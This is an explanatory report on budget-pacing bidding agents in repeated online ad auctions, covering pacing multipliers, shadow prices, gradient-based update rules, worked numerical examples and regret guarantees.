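# Learning agents in repeated auctions with budgets: convergence, equilibrium and welfare

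## Repeated auctions, budgets and agents that bid

A repeated auction is a long series of sales in which the same bidders compete for similar goods. Online advertising is the most familiar case. Each time someone opens a web page or types a search, advertisers may compete in an auction to show that person an ad. An advertiser typically enters thousands or millions of these auctions in one campaign (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026, *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*) and has a single fixed budget for all of them. Nobody can set that many bids by hand, so a program called a bidding agent tracks its spending and learns how high to bid.

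Most of the theory comes from work on advertising, but its mathematics uses only values, bids, payments and budgets, so it applies to any repeated auction that meets its assumptions.

### A single round

The standard model has T rounds, and in each round a seller offers one item. In advertising, the item is an impression, meaning one ad slot on a page that one user is loading. Every agent has a value for the item, which is the most it would pay, and submits a bid. The highest bid wins.

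Values change from round to round because users differ. Afiouni and Kroer describe the usual calculation, in which the agent multiplies the advertiser's stated value for a click by the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to click. If a click is worth $2 to the advertiser and the user has a 3% chance of clicking, the impression is worth 6 cents.

The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, while the winner of a second-price auction pays the highest losing bid or slightly more. In an example from X's *Bidding and auctions FAQs*, an advertiser who bids $1.40 against an otherwise identical ad at $1.00 pays $1.01. OpenAI sells the ads in ChatGPT through a second-price auction that also weighs each ad's relevance, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions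 in Online Advertising*).

In a second-price auction, an agent's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so an agent with no budget limit can do no better than bid its value. Suppose the value is 1.0. Bidding higher changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is above 1.0, and then the agent pays more than the item is worth to it. Bidding lower changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is below 1.0, and then the agent loses an item it could have bought for less than its value. Economists call bidding one's value truthful bidding, and they call an auction truthful if it makes such bidding optimal. A first-price auction is not truthful, because an agent that bids 1.0 and wins also pays 1.0 and gains nothing. It should bid less, by an amount that depends on how its rivals bid.

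A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition leaves open whether agents that adjust their bids step by step would ever reach an equilibrium.

### How a budget links the rounds

The budget B is the most an agent may pay over the horizon of T rounds. The target spend rate ρ = B/T is the amount per round that would use up the budget exactly at the end. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, treat B as a hard limit that payments cannot exceed, however the values turn out. An agent that has spent everything drops out of the remaining rounds. Some of the models that Aggarwal and colleagues survey require only that the expected payment per round stay within ρ, which is easier to analyse but lets total payments exceed B in an unlucky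 run.

Suppose an agent enters 100 second-price auctions with a budget of 25, so ρ is 0.25. The best rival bid is 0.5 in every round, and ties go to the agent. The agent's value alternates between 1.0 and 0.6, starting at 1.0, so every item is worth more than its price.

If the agent bids truthfully, it wins every round until its budget runs out after 50 rounds. The item is worth 1.0 in half of those rounds and 0.6 in the other half, so the agent collects a total value of 25 + 15 = 40. It then sits out the other 50 rounds, including 25 in which the item is worth 1.0.

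If the agent multiplies every bid by 0.7, it bids 0.7 in the high-value rounds, which it wins, and 0.42 in the others, which it loses. It again wins 50 rounds and pays 25, but now collects a value of 50.

| Strategy | Rounds won | Paid | Value won | Value minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid full value | 50 (the first 50) | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Bid full value in 50 rounds picked at random | 50 | 25 | 40 on average | 15 on average |
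| Multiply every bid by 0.7 | 50 (all high-value) | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The middle row shows that making the money last is not enough. An agent that skips rounds at random, which Gaitonde and colleagues discuss as throttling, also stays in the market to the end but gains nothing by it. Scaling the bids works because the agent then wins only items with a high value relative to their price. If α is the pacing multiplier, the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent scales its value v, then the bid αv beats a price p only when v/p is at least 1/α. With α = 0.7, the agent buys only items worth at least 1.43 times their price, so it buys the high-value items, which are worth 2 times their price, and skips the others, which are worth 1.2 times. The budget links the rounds because money spent on a low-value item is no longer available for a high-value item later.

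Any multiplier from 0.5 up to just under 0.83 would have done equally well, but the agent could work that out in advance only if it knew the prices and its own future values. The best multiplier also depends on the payment rule. In a first-price version of the example, an agent that bids its full value runs out of money by round 31, having won items worth exactly the 25 it paid. It would have to lower its multiplier to 0.5 to win all 50 high-value rounds.

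### Goals and constraints

A value maximiser bids to win as much total value as its constraints allow, while a utility maximiser bids to maximise total value minus payments. Aggarwal and colleagues write both objectives as value minus λ times payments, with λ = 0 for a value maximiser and λ = 1 for a utility maximiser. They remark that value maximisation suits advertisers who count clicks or sales but would struggle to put a monetary figure on each.

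In the example, both kinds of agent prefer the multiplier of 0.7, since every strategy in the table costs the same. Their choices can differ when money is left over. With the budget raised to 60 and a few added rounds in which the item is worth 0.4 and still costs 0.5, a utility maximiser doesn't buy those items. A value maximiser constrained only by its budget bids above its value to buy them, because it has no use for unspent money. Gaitonde and colleagues rule this out by assuming that value maximisers may scale bids down but never up. Under that restriction, in a second-price auction, the best policy for both kinds of agent is to use the largest multiplier up to 1 that keeps spending within the budget.

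Many advertisers also set a return-on-spend constraint, which requires total value to be at least τ times total payments. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes a commercial version, a target return on ad spend (ROAS). A shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for every $1 of advertising sets a target of 500%, or τ = 5, though Google promises only to try to reach it.

A budget limits an agent's spending regardless of the value it receives, while a return constraint lets spending grow as long as the return stays high enough. If the 100-round example has no budget but requires τ = 1.8, the agent can win all 50 high-value rounds and 16 low-value ones, paying 33 for a value of 59.6. A seventeenth low-value win would break the constraint. Because the requirement applies to the total, high returns in some rounds can offset low returns in others. Gaitonde and colleagues warn against confusing it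 with a limit on the price in each round, which allows no such offsetting.

A campaign can have both a budget and a return constraint, and then it matters which one binds. Google also offers a target cost per sale or other customer action, which is another form of return constraint. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign that has a target of $10 but is short of budget and has been paying $5. Google announced that from 17 August 2026 its bidding would steer such campaigns towards the $10 target. A budget of $100 a day would then buy 10 sales instead of 20. If the advertiser leaves the target unchanged, such a campaign therefore no longer behaves like the value maximiser of the theory. Google advises advertisers who want to keep the old result to lower the target to $5 or switch to a strategy that spends the budget without a target. Google's *Frequently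 asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* states that the auction rules and budget limits stay the same.

### Who runs the agents

The agent may belong to the advertising platform or to a third party. Often the advertiser gives the platform a budget, a target audience and a value or goal, and the platform bids on its behalf. One company may therefore run the agents of advertisers who compete in the same auction. The models still treat the agents as independent, each tracking its own spending.

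Gaitonde and colleagues call bidding agents "near-universally adopted across all mature advertising platforms", and the platforms' own documentation supports this for default settings. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, updated in November 2025, describes pacing as the standard setting, under which Meta enters the ad in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day. An advertiser can switch pacing off, for a flash sale for instance, and Meta then bids the full maximum and warns that the budget may run out early. In OpenAI's newer market, the default for eligible new groups of ads is close to a textbook value maximiser with a budget. According to *Maximize Results Bid Strategy*, the system sets bids automatically to get as many clicks or other results as the budget allows, with no guarantee about cost per result.

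Figures for the whole industry are harder to find. Google says on an undated marketing page, *Demystifying automation*, that over 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. Automated bidding is a broader category than budget pacing, so this figure does not measure how many advertisers use an agent that scales bids to fit a budget.

Real daily budgets are looser than B in the model, because Google and OpenAI both apply the hard limit over a period longer than a day. Google may spend up to twice the average daily budget on one day, but it charges no more than 30.4 times that average over a monthly billing cycle. In OpenAI's *Budget pacing*, a daily budget is an average over a week that starts on Sunday.

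### What an agent observes

Gaitonde and colleagues assume that an agent sees its own values and bids, whether it won and what it paid, but it doesn't need to see anyone else's bids. This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a slot machine who learns only what the chosen lever pays. The agent may not even know its own value for certain. In *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the agent bids based on a prediction of its value and may learn the true value only some time after the auction.

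A platform's own bidding agent has better information than an outside agent. It can use the platform's click predictions and market statistics. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists device, location, time of day and the text of the search among the signals used in each bid. An outside agent without access to the click predictions can only bid a price per click, which the platform multiplies by the predicted click rate. An outside agent may also receive data late. OpenAI refreshes advertisers' click counts about every 15 minutes but warns that spending figures may lag by seven or eight hours, a long delay when managing a daily budget.

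An agent can adjust by a simple rule, lowering its multiplier when it spends faster than its target and raising it when it spends more slowly. Microsoft describes a system that checks a campaign's progress about every 15 minutes. In its example, the daily budget is 2,000 ad impressions rather than a sum of money, and the campaign has served 1,200 by 8 p.m. At its current pace of 25 every 15 minutes, it would serve only 400 of the remaining 800 by midnight, so the system raises its bids. Learning takes time, and Meta tells advertisers that its system must find the best bid again after a budget change. It asks them to make such changes no more than two or three times a day.

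### When everyone learns at once

So far the rival price has been fixed at 0.5. Suppose instead that it is the bid of a second agent, which values every item at 0.8 and currently uses a multiplier of 0.625. This agent is underspending, so it raises its multiplier to 0.75 and bids 0.6. The first agent, still using a multiplier of 0.7, wins the same high-value rounds as before but now pays 0.6 for each. At that price, its budget of 25 would cover only 41 of them over the full horizon. It is now overspending even though its own bids haven't changed, so it lowers its multiplier. Once its high-value bids fall below 0.6, the second agent starts to win those rounds too, spends more, and has a reason to lower its own multiplier.

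Each agent is thus learning about a market that keeps changing as the other agents learn. Gaitonde and colleagues stress that results may fail under these conditions if they assume prices come from one fixed distribution. Afiouni and Kroer describe the whole market as a dynamical system of controllers that interact only through the prices they create for each other.

The rest of the report addresses three questions about such a system. The first is whether the multipliers converge or the agents keep reacting to one another indefinitely. The second is where the multipliers converge, if they do, and whether the same market could have converged to a different point. The third is how good the resulting allocation is, judged by liquid welfare, which counts the value each agent wins only up to its budget.

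## The pacing rule: how an agent learns to spend its budget

A pacing rule lets an agent look for a good multiplier without knowing prices or its own values in advance. The agent bids, sees what it paid and corrects its multiplier. Most of the theory is about a rule derived by treating each unit of budget as if it had a price.

### The price of a unit of budget

Write v_t for the agent's value in round t and p_t for the best rival bid, and let x_t be 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. A utility maximiser in second-price auctions faces this problem:

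maximise Σ (v_t − p_t) x_t subject to Σ p_t x_t ≤ B

The budget ties all T decisions together. Lagrange's method unties them by replacing the hard limit with a charge of μ on every unit of money spent and a credit of μ for every unit of budget. The resulting expression is the Lagrangian:

L = Σ (v_t − p_t) x_t − μ (Σ p_t x_t − B) = μB + Σ [v_t − (1+μ) p_t] x_t

Once μ is fixed, each bracket concerns a single round. The agent should win the round when its bracket is positive, that is, when p_t is below v_t/(1+μ). The agent doesn't know p_t when it bids, but by bidding v_t/(1+μ) it wins exactly the rounds in which the price is lower than that. *Analysis of Dual-Based PID Controllers through Convolutional Mirror Descent* (Balseiro, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as truthful bidding by an agent whose value is v_t/(1+μ). The pacing multiplier is therefore α = 1/(1+μ).

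The shadow price μ is also a required rate of return, because the agent wins exactly when (v_t − p_t)/p_t ≥ μ. At α = 0.7, for example, μ is 0.43, so the agent requires a return of at least 43 cents per dollar spent. For a value maximiser, the bracket is v_t − μp_t and the bid is v_t/μ, which is still a multiple of value, but with multiplier 1/μ instead of 1/(1 + μ).

The Lagrangian can also be used to check whether a given μ is right. For any μ of zero or more, the largest possible L is at least as high as the best utility the budget allows, because L is at least the plan's utility whenever a plan stays within budget. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, build their algorithms on this upper bound, called the dual function. In the 100-round example, the bound equals 30 − 25μ for μ up to 0.2, stays at 25 until μ = 1, and then rises. The multiplier of 0.7 earned a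 utility of 25, so no strategy within the budget could have done better. The values of μ from 0.2 to 1, where the bound is flat, correspond to the equally good multipliers from 0.83 down to 0.5.

This argument doesn't require rivals to pace their bids, as *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out. But it takes those bids as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that bids high to drain a rival's budget and face lower prices later. In *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets*, Celli, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues (2022) assume that agents don't do this, which they consider reasonable in large markets.

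Celli and colleagues also compare the agent to someone packing a knapsack who may cut the last item to fit. The packer ranks items by value per unit of price and takes them in order until the money runs out or the next item isn't worth its price. The cut matters because an agent with a fixed multiplier accepts or rejects all items with the same ratio of value to price together. With a budget of 30 in the example, the ideal plan is to buy all 50 high-value items and 10 of the 50 low-value ones. With a fixed multiplier just below 0.83, the agent buys none of the low-value items and leaves 5 unspent. With one just above 0.83, it buys every item until the money runs out after round 60. An agent can come close to the ideal plan by repeatedly adjusting its multiplier to either side of this threshold. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni note that the gap between the dual bound and the best achievable result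 stays below a constant however many rounds there are.

### Why one multiplier is not enough in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid b_t, so the bracket becomes v_t − (1+μ)b_t. The agent still behaves as if its value were v_t/(1+μ), but it now has to shade its bid, or bid below that amount. *Multi-Platform Budget Management in Ad Markets with Non-IC Auctions* (2023) writes the best bid as σ(v_t/(1+μ)), where σ is the shading function that an agent without a budget would use in the same auction. An agent that spreads one budget over several platforms uses the same μ everywhere and a different σ for each auction.

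Whether one multiplier is enough depends on the shape of σ. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, σ halves its input, and the agent's best bid is again a fixed fraction of the value. If the highest rival bid is always 0.5, as in the example, the agent's best bid is 0.5 for every item worth buying. In a first-price auction with a budget of 50, an agent that bids 0.5 every time buys all 100 items and gets a utility of 80 − 50 = 30. No single multiplier can match this. With a multiplier of 0.5, the agent wins only the high-value items, for a utility of 25. If the multiplier is high enough to win the low-value items too, the agent bids 0.83 for the high-value items and overpays for them.

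*Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) therefore distinguishes value pacing, which scales the value before shading, from scaling the bid. In its symmetric model, bidders in equilibrium scale their values in the same way in first-price and second-price auctions, so methods for learning μ in second-price auctions may also work for the scaling step in first-price auctions.

Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos's *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a plain multiplier as the usual choice on very large platforms, even where the auction is not truthful. Gaitonde and colleagues say that an outside agent that can't see the platform's click predictions has no alternative.

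### The update, line by line

*Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) introduced adaptive pacing, a family of strategies in which an agent adjusts its bids based on its own spending. The version that Gaitonde and colleagues use takes a budget B, a horizon T, a step size ε and an upper limit μ̄ on the shadow price, and proceeds as follows.

1. Set μ = 0 and ρ = B/T. The agent starts by bidding its full value.
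2. In each round, observe the value v and bid v/(1+μ), or the remaining budget if that is smaller.
3. Observe the payment z, which is zero after a loss, and subtract it from the remaining budget.
4. Replace μ by μ − ε(ρ − z). If the result is below 0, use 0, and if it is above μ̄, use μ̄.
5. Stop when the budget is gone.

The agent learns in the fourth step, where a payment above ρ raises μ and so lowers the next bids. Clipping μ to the range from 0 to μ̄ is called a projection, and the lower limit of 0 keeps the agent from ever bidding above its value. The agent uses only its own payment, so the rule works under bandit feedback.

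The rule is a form of gradient descent, a method for minimizing a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each round contributes one term to the dual function, and Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni show that the slope of that term is ρ − z. The agent thus steps downhill on the upper bound from the Lagrangian, using one round's payment to estimate the slope.

Outside second-price auctions, the update descends a different function. Let Z(μ) be the agent's expected payment per round at shadow price μ. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the rule minimises H(μ) = ρμ − ∫₀^μ Z(x) dx, whose slope is ρ − Z(μ). The minimum lies where expected spending equals the target, whether or not spending that much is best for the agent. In the first-price example with a budget of 50, the rule would stay near μ = 0.2, spend the whole budget and earn a utility of about 10, while a multiplier of 0.5 would have earned 25.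 Balseiro and Gur left the extension to first-price auctions open, and *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) gave a learning algorithm for that case.

### A worked run

The agent now plays the original second-price example, with B = 25, ρ = 0.25, a constant rival bid of 0.5 and a step size of ε = 0.1. A win costs 0.5, which is 0.25 above the target, so μ rises by 0.025. After a loss, μ falls by 0.025 because the agent spends nothing.

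| Round | Value | μ before | Bid | Payment | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 91 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.50 (all that is left) | 0.5 | 0.225 |

The agent wins the first nine rounds, and μ climbs to 0.225. In round 10 it bids too little to win a low-value item. From then on it wins every high-value item and loses every low-value one, while μ alternates between 0.2 and 0.225. It learns the right behaviour without seeing rivals' losing bids or knowing future values.

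The budget runs out in round 91, after 46 high-value wins and 4 low-value ones, for a total value of 48.4. The best possible total was 50. The whole shortfall comes from the starting phase, when the agent spent 2.0 on four low-value items before learning to avoid them. That money would have bought the high-value items in rounds 93, 95, 97 and 99, so each low-value win reduced the total value by 0.4.

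The agent does much worse with a smaller step. With ε = 0.01, μ has reached only 0.125 by round 50, which is too low to exclude the low-value items. The agent therefore wins all of the first 50 rounds, runs out of budget and collects 40, the same as without pacing. With ε = 0.5 it collects 49.6. A large step does no visible harm in this example because the price never changes. When prices vary, it makes each bid depend heavily on the last few payments. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni balance this sensitivity against the slow learning of small steps with a step size of the order of 1/√T, which is about 0.1 for 100 rounds.

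A better starting value of μ also helps. An agent that began at μ = 0.2 would have won all 50 high-value items. In their simulations, Gaitonde and colleagues set each campaign's initial shadow price proportional to 1/ρ, so that agents with tighter budgets start with lower bids.

### What the shadow price records about past spending

In any round without clipping, the update can be turned around to give the payment: z_t = ρ + (μ_{t+1} − μ_t)/ε. Adding this up from round t₁ to round t₂ − 1 cancels all the intermediate values of μ:

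total payments = ρ (t₂ − t₁) + (μ_{t₂} − μ_{t₁})/ε

Gaitonde and colleagues write the number of rounds as t₂ − t₁ − 1, but the sum contains t₂ − t₁ payments. In the worked run, 91 rounds at 0.25 make 22.75, and the rise in μ from 0 to 0.225 adds 2.25, which gives the full budget of 25. The identity holds for any values, prices and rivals. If μ is the same at the start and end of an interval, the agent has spent exactly ρ per round on average.

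The identity also limits how early the money can run out. By round τ the agent has spent at most ρτ plus the largest possible rise in μ divided by ε. Clipping at zero doesn't weaken this limit, because it occurs only when the agent has spent less than ρ. Balseiro and Gur's bound, as Gaitonde and colleagues restate it, is

T − τ ≤ μ̄/(ερ) + v̄/ρ

where τ is the round in which the agent stops and v̄ is the highest possible value. The last term allows for the final stretch, when less than one full bid remains. The bound holds for any sequence of values and rival bids, provided the winner never pays more than its bid. It also requires μ̄ to be at least v̄/ρ − 1, so that even the highest bid at the upper limit is no more than ρ, and εv̄ to be at most 1, so that no single step overshoots that limit.

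The bound is useless for the worked run because, with μ̄ = 3, it allows the agent to stop up to 124 rounds early in a campaign of 100. The agent actually stopped 9 rounds early. The bound becomes informative over longer horizons. With the same ρ and a step of 1/√T, it allows the agent to miss at most about the last 12% of the campaign for T = 10,000 and 1.2% for T = 1,000,000.

Clipping μ at zero also has a drawback, because the agent loses its record of past savings. Suppose no item in the first 50 rounds is worth its price and the example's usual pattern starts in round 51. The agent still has its entire budget of 25, enough to buy all 50 remaining items. But because μ has stayed at zero and the agent still aims to spend 0.25 per round, it wins only 29 items and finishes with 10.5 unspent.

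### Other ways to adjust the bid

Many other rules use the same error, g = ρ − z, and differ mainly in what they adjust with it.

| Rule | Adjusts | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient pacing | μ | μ − εg |
| Daily multiplicative rule | α | α·exp(−ε) if the money ran out that day, otherwise α·exp(ε), up to 1 |
| Multiplicative weights | μ | μ·exp(−εg) |
| Optimistic gradient | μ | μ − εg + (ε/2) × the previous g |
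| Proportional-integral controller | μ | μ − K_P g − K_I × a weighted sum of recent errors |
| Direct multiplier update | α | α + ηg |
| Direct bid update | the bid b | b + ηg |
| Throttling | the probability θ of entering | higher after underspending, lower after overspending |

The daily rule is the oldest of these. *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proposed it for advertisers who bid on search keywords. Each day's adjustment depends only on whether the money ran out, not on how far the agent missed its target, so the multiplier keeps changing unless it reaches 1. An advertiser can use the rule knowing only the relative values of its keywords.

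The multiplicative-weights rule changes μ by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. At μ = 0.2, a win in the example raises μ by about 0.005, a fifth of the gradient step. The agent must start with μ above zero, since a percentage change would leave μ = 0 unchanged.

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni treat this rule and gradient pacing as two cases of one algorithm, mirror descent. Each round, the algorithm chooses the new μ to minimise gμ + V(μ, μ_t)/ε, where V measures the distance from the current shadow price μ_t. Setting V to half the squared difference gives the gradient update, and basing V on the function μ log μ gives the multiplicative one. In the later paper, Balseiro and colleagues show that mirror descent also covers rules that multiply α by a factor depending on g, which are graded versions of the daily rule.

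An optimistic step updates μ as if the latest change in the error will continue, which helps when payments drift gradually. In the second phase of the worked run, where wins and losses alternate, the forecast is wrong every time, and the swings in μ grow from 0.025 to 0.0375. Gaitonde and colleagues also analyse optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader, which recomputes μ each round from the sum of all past errors and clips only the result. The sum retains early savings, so in the example with 50 empty rounds, an agent using this rule would bid its full value throughout the second half and buy all 50 items.

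Engineers often derive the same kinds of rule from control theory. A proportional controller reacts to the latest error, an integral controller to the accumulated errors and a derivative controller to the change between the last two. Balseiro and colleagues show that the proportional version, applied to μ, is gradient pacing with K_P = ε. The derivative term corresponds to an optimistic step. Because μ is already a running total of past errors, an integral term that sums the full history again keeps correcting after spending has returned to target, and μ oscillates without settling. Balseiro and colleagues therefore give older errors exponentially less weight, which turns the integral term into what optimisation researchers call momentum.

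Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions*, drop the shadow price and update the bid directly by b ← b + η(ρ − z). They study agents for which every win is worth the same, so there are no values to scale. If η is below 1 and the first bid is at most ρ, such an agent never runs out of money. The payment z is at most b, so the next bid is at least (1−η)b + ηρ, and a bid that starts at or below ρ never falls below its starting level. Total payments equal ρT minus 1/η times the bid's total rise, and since that rise is never negative, they cannot exceed the budget ρT.

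Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos apply the same update to the multiplier for agents whose values vary, and they let the multiplier rise above 1. In the 100-round example with η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.25, the agent loses the first ten rounds while its bids climb. It then wins all 45 remaining high-value items and ends with 2.5 unspent. It loses 5 units of value in the starting phase, compared with 1.6 for gradient pacing, but it is guaranteed to still be in the market in the last round.

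Throttling changes how often the agent takes part in auctions and leaves its bid unchanged. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) models it with a single probability θ per bidder and an independent random draw for each auction. In *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets*, Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021) list throttling and multiplicative pacing among the most popular ways to manage budgets. Throttling skips good and bad items alike, but this is not a drawback when all items offer the same value per unit of price. In that case, an agent with a fixed multiplier wins either everything or nothing, while an agent that bids its full value in half the auctions wins about half the items and spends about half as much as it would by entering them all.

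## Regret: what one learning agent can guarantee itself

In the 100-round example, gradient pacing with a step size of 0.1 collected a value of 48.4, while a fixed multiplier of 0.7 would have collected 50. The difference of 1.6 is the agent's regret. In general, regret is the value a benchmark strategy would have collected over the T rounds minus the value the agent collected. The usual benchmark is the best fixed multiplier in hindsight, the one that would have collected the most within the budget if used in every round.

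Gaitonde and colleagues point out that the comparison ignores how rivals would have reacted to different bids. Even so, the benchmark is demanding in second-price auctions. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) report in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that an agent restricted to multipliers loses at most the value of one item, provided tied bidders can share an item.

Theorists study how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. An algorithm has vanishing regret if its regret per round tends to zero as T increases. If values are at most 1 and we ignore constants, regret of √T over a million rounds is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Regret proportional to T means the agent keeps losing the same amount per round however long it learns.

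### When rival bids come from a fixed distribution

In a stochastic environment, each round's value and rival bids come from one fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds. This assumption suits a small bidder entering a large market in which bidding has already settled. In an adversarial environment, values and rival bids can follow any sequence and may respond to the agent's earlier bids.

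For a utility maximiser in second-price auctions, gradient pacing with a step size of 1/√T has regret of order √T in a stochastic environment. Balseiro and Gur proved this under extra convexity assumptions, which Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni later removed. The step size balances two errors. With step size ε, gradient descent loses an amount of order 1/ε while μ moves from its starting point to the right level, and an amount of order εT because every noisy payment moves μ. At ε = 1/√T, both are of order √T. Stopping early adds at most about 1/ε to the loss, by the bound in the previous section. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even with only two actions.

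Gaitonde and colleagues extend the analysis to auctions with a property they call monotone bang-per-buck. Hold the rivals' bids fixed, and let x(b) be the amount of the item that the agent receives when it bids b and p(b) what it pays. The auction has the property if, for any two bids b ≤ b′,

p(b′) − p(b) ≥ b · (x(b′) − x(b))

That is, an agent that raises its bid from b pays at least b for each extra unit it wins. Suppose the best rival bid is 0.5 and the agent raises its bid from 0.4 to 0.7. It now wins and pays 0.7 in a first-price auction or 0.5 in a second-price auction, both above 0.4. A third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, lacks this property. If the third-highest bid were 0.2, the agent would pay only 0.2, which is less than 0.4.

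The property ensures that each additional dollar buys no more value than the one before. As in a second-price auction, a value maximiser that can't bid above its value therefore does best with the largest multiplier, up to 1, that keeps its spending within the budget. The pacing rule searches for this multiplier.

In these auctions, gradient pacing has regret of at most order T^(3/4). The rate is weaker because the rule minimises the function H from the previous section rather than the agent's own loss. Gradient descent keeps the total error in H at order √T. But H is flat near its minimum, so an error of h in H can correspond to a spending error of order √h, and the value lost is at most proportional to the spending error. In the worst case, the error in H is spread evenly at 1/√T per round, so the spending error is of order T^(−1/4) per round, which adds up to T^(3/4). The argument depends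 on expected spending changing smoothly with μ, which is plausible when impressions vary a lot but false in the 100-round example, where spending jumps at μ = 0.2. Gaitonde and colleagues say the rate may not be the best possible.

For a value maximiser, this bound holds against the best fixed multiplier of at most 1. For a utility maximiser in first-price auctions, it holds only against the multiplier at which the agent spends its budget. That multiplier may be a poor choice, as in the earlier first-price example.

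A return-on-spend constraint makes learning even harder. In *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints*, Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues (2023) give the agent one shadow price for each constraint and have it bid according to the higher of the two. The agent never violates either constraint and needs to see only its own outcomes, but the regret bound rises to T^(7/8).

### First-price auctions and what the agent must see

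In a first-price auction, how much an agent should shade its bid depends on how its rivals bid. The agent therefore has to learn the distribution of their bids as well as μ, and its regret depends on what it sees after each round.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets*, start with an agent that learns the highest rival bid after every auction. They note that Google's ad exchange tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The agent uses past rival bids to estimate the chance that any bid would win. It then chooses the bid b with the highest estimated expectation of v − (1+μ)b, counting a loss as zero, and updates μ using the estimated cost of that bid instead of its actual payment. Regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best strategy that knows the distributions of the agent's values and the highest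 rival bid and stays within the budget.

Under mild assumptions on the distribution of values, the same rate holds if the agent sees the highest rival bid only when it loses. After a loss, the agent knows how every bid would have done, and after a win, it knows that any higher bid would also have won. Both results assume that the agent's value is independent of its rivals' bids.

Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints*, allow values and rival bids to be correlated. Their benchmark is the best Lipschitz bidding function, a rule from values to bids whose slope stays below a fixed limit. A fixed multiplier would be too weak a benchmark, as in the earlier first-price example with a constant rival bid of 0.5. In their version of that example, a value maximiser has a budget of T/2 and values of 0.5 or 1, equally likely.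 Always bidding 0.5 yields a total value of 0.75T, while the best fixed multipliers yield only 0.5T, so an agent with no regret against them could still miss a third of the attainable value.

If the agent sees the highest rival bid after every round, the algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and satisfies both a budget and a return constraint. Under bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), even if every item has the same value to the agent. The proof uses a distribution of rival bids under which nearly all of the agent's possible bids look equally good and one is slightly better, so the agent must test inferior bids for many rounds to find it.

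| Stochastic environment | Benchmark | What the agent sees | Regret | Per round at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, utility maximiser | Best fixed multiplier | Own payment | √T | 0.001 |
| Monotone bang-per-buck, value maximiser (Gaitonde and colleagues) | Best fixed multiplier up to 1 | Own payment | T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| First- or second-price with budget and return constraint (Lucier and colleagues) | Best multiplier that meets both constraints | Own outcome | T^(7/8) | 0.18 |
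| First-price (Wang and colleagues) | Best strategy within budget | Highest rival bid, always or after losses | √T | 0.001 |
| First-price (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao) | Best Lipschitz function | Highest rival bid | √T | 0.001 |
| First-price (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao) | Best Lipschitz function | Own outcome | At least T^(2/3), at most T^(3/4) | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. The upper bound in the last row also requires that the agent know the distribution of its values and that those values be independent of rival bids.

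### The spend-or-save dilemma

None of these guarantees holds in an adversarial environment. Suppose a value maximiser has a budget of 25 for 100 rounds, and the price is always 0.5, so it can afford 50 wins. Every item in the first 50 rounds is worth 1. The items in the last 50 rounds are either all worth 0 or all worth 10. The agent can't tell which until round 51, when it has already decided how much of its budget to save.

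| Share of budget spent in the first half | Value if later items are worth 0 (best: 50) | Value if later items are worth 10 (best: 500) | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Half | 25 | 275 | 225 |
| A tenth | 5 | 455 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 500 | 50 |

The smallest worst-case regret is 45, which the agent gets by spending a tenth of its budget early. Making every phase and the budget k times as large also multiplies the regret by k, so regret per round stays at 0.45. Randomising doesn't help, because expected regret depends only on the expected share spent early. The benchmark uses a single multiplier in each world. A multiplier of 1 wins the first 50 items, and a multiplier of 0.1 skips them and wins the later items worth 10.

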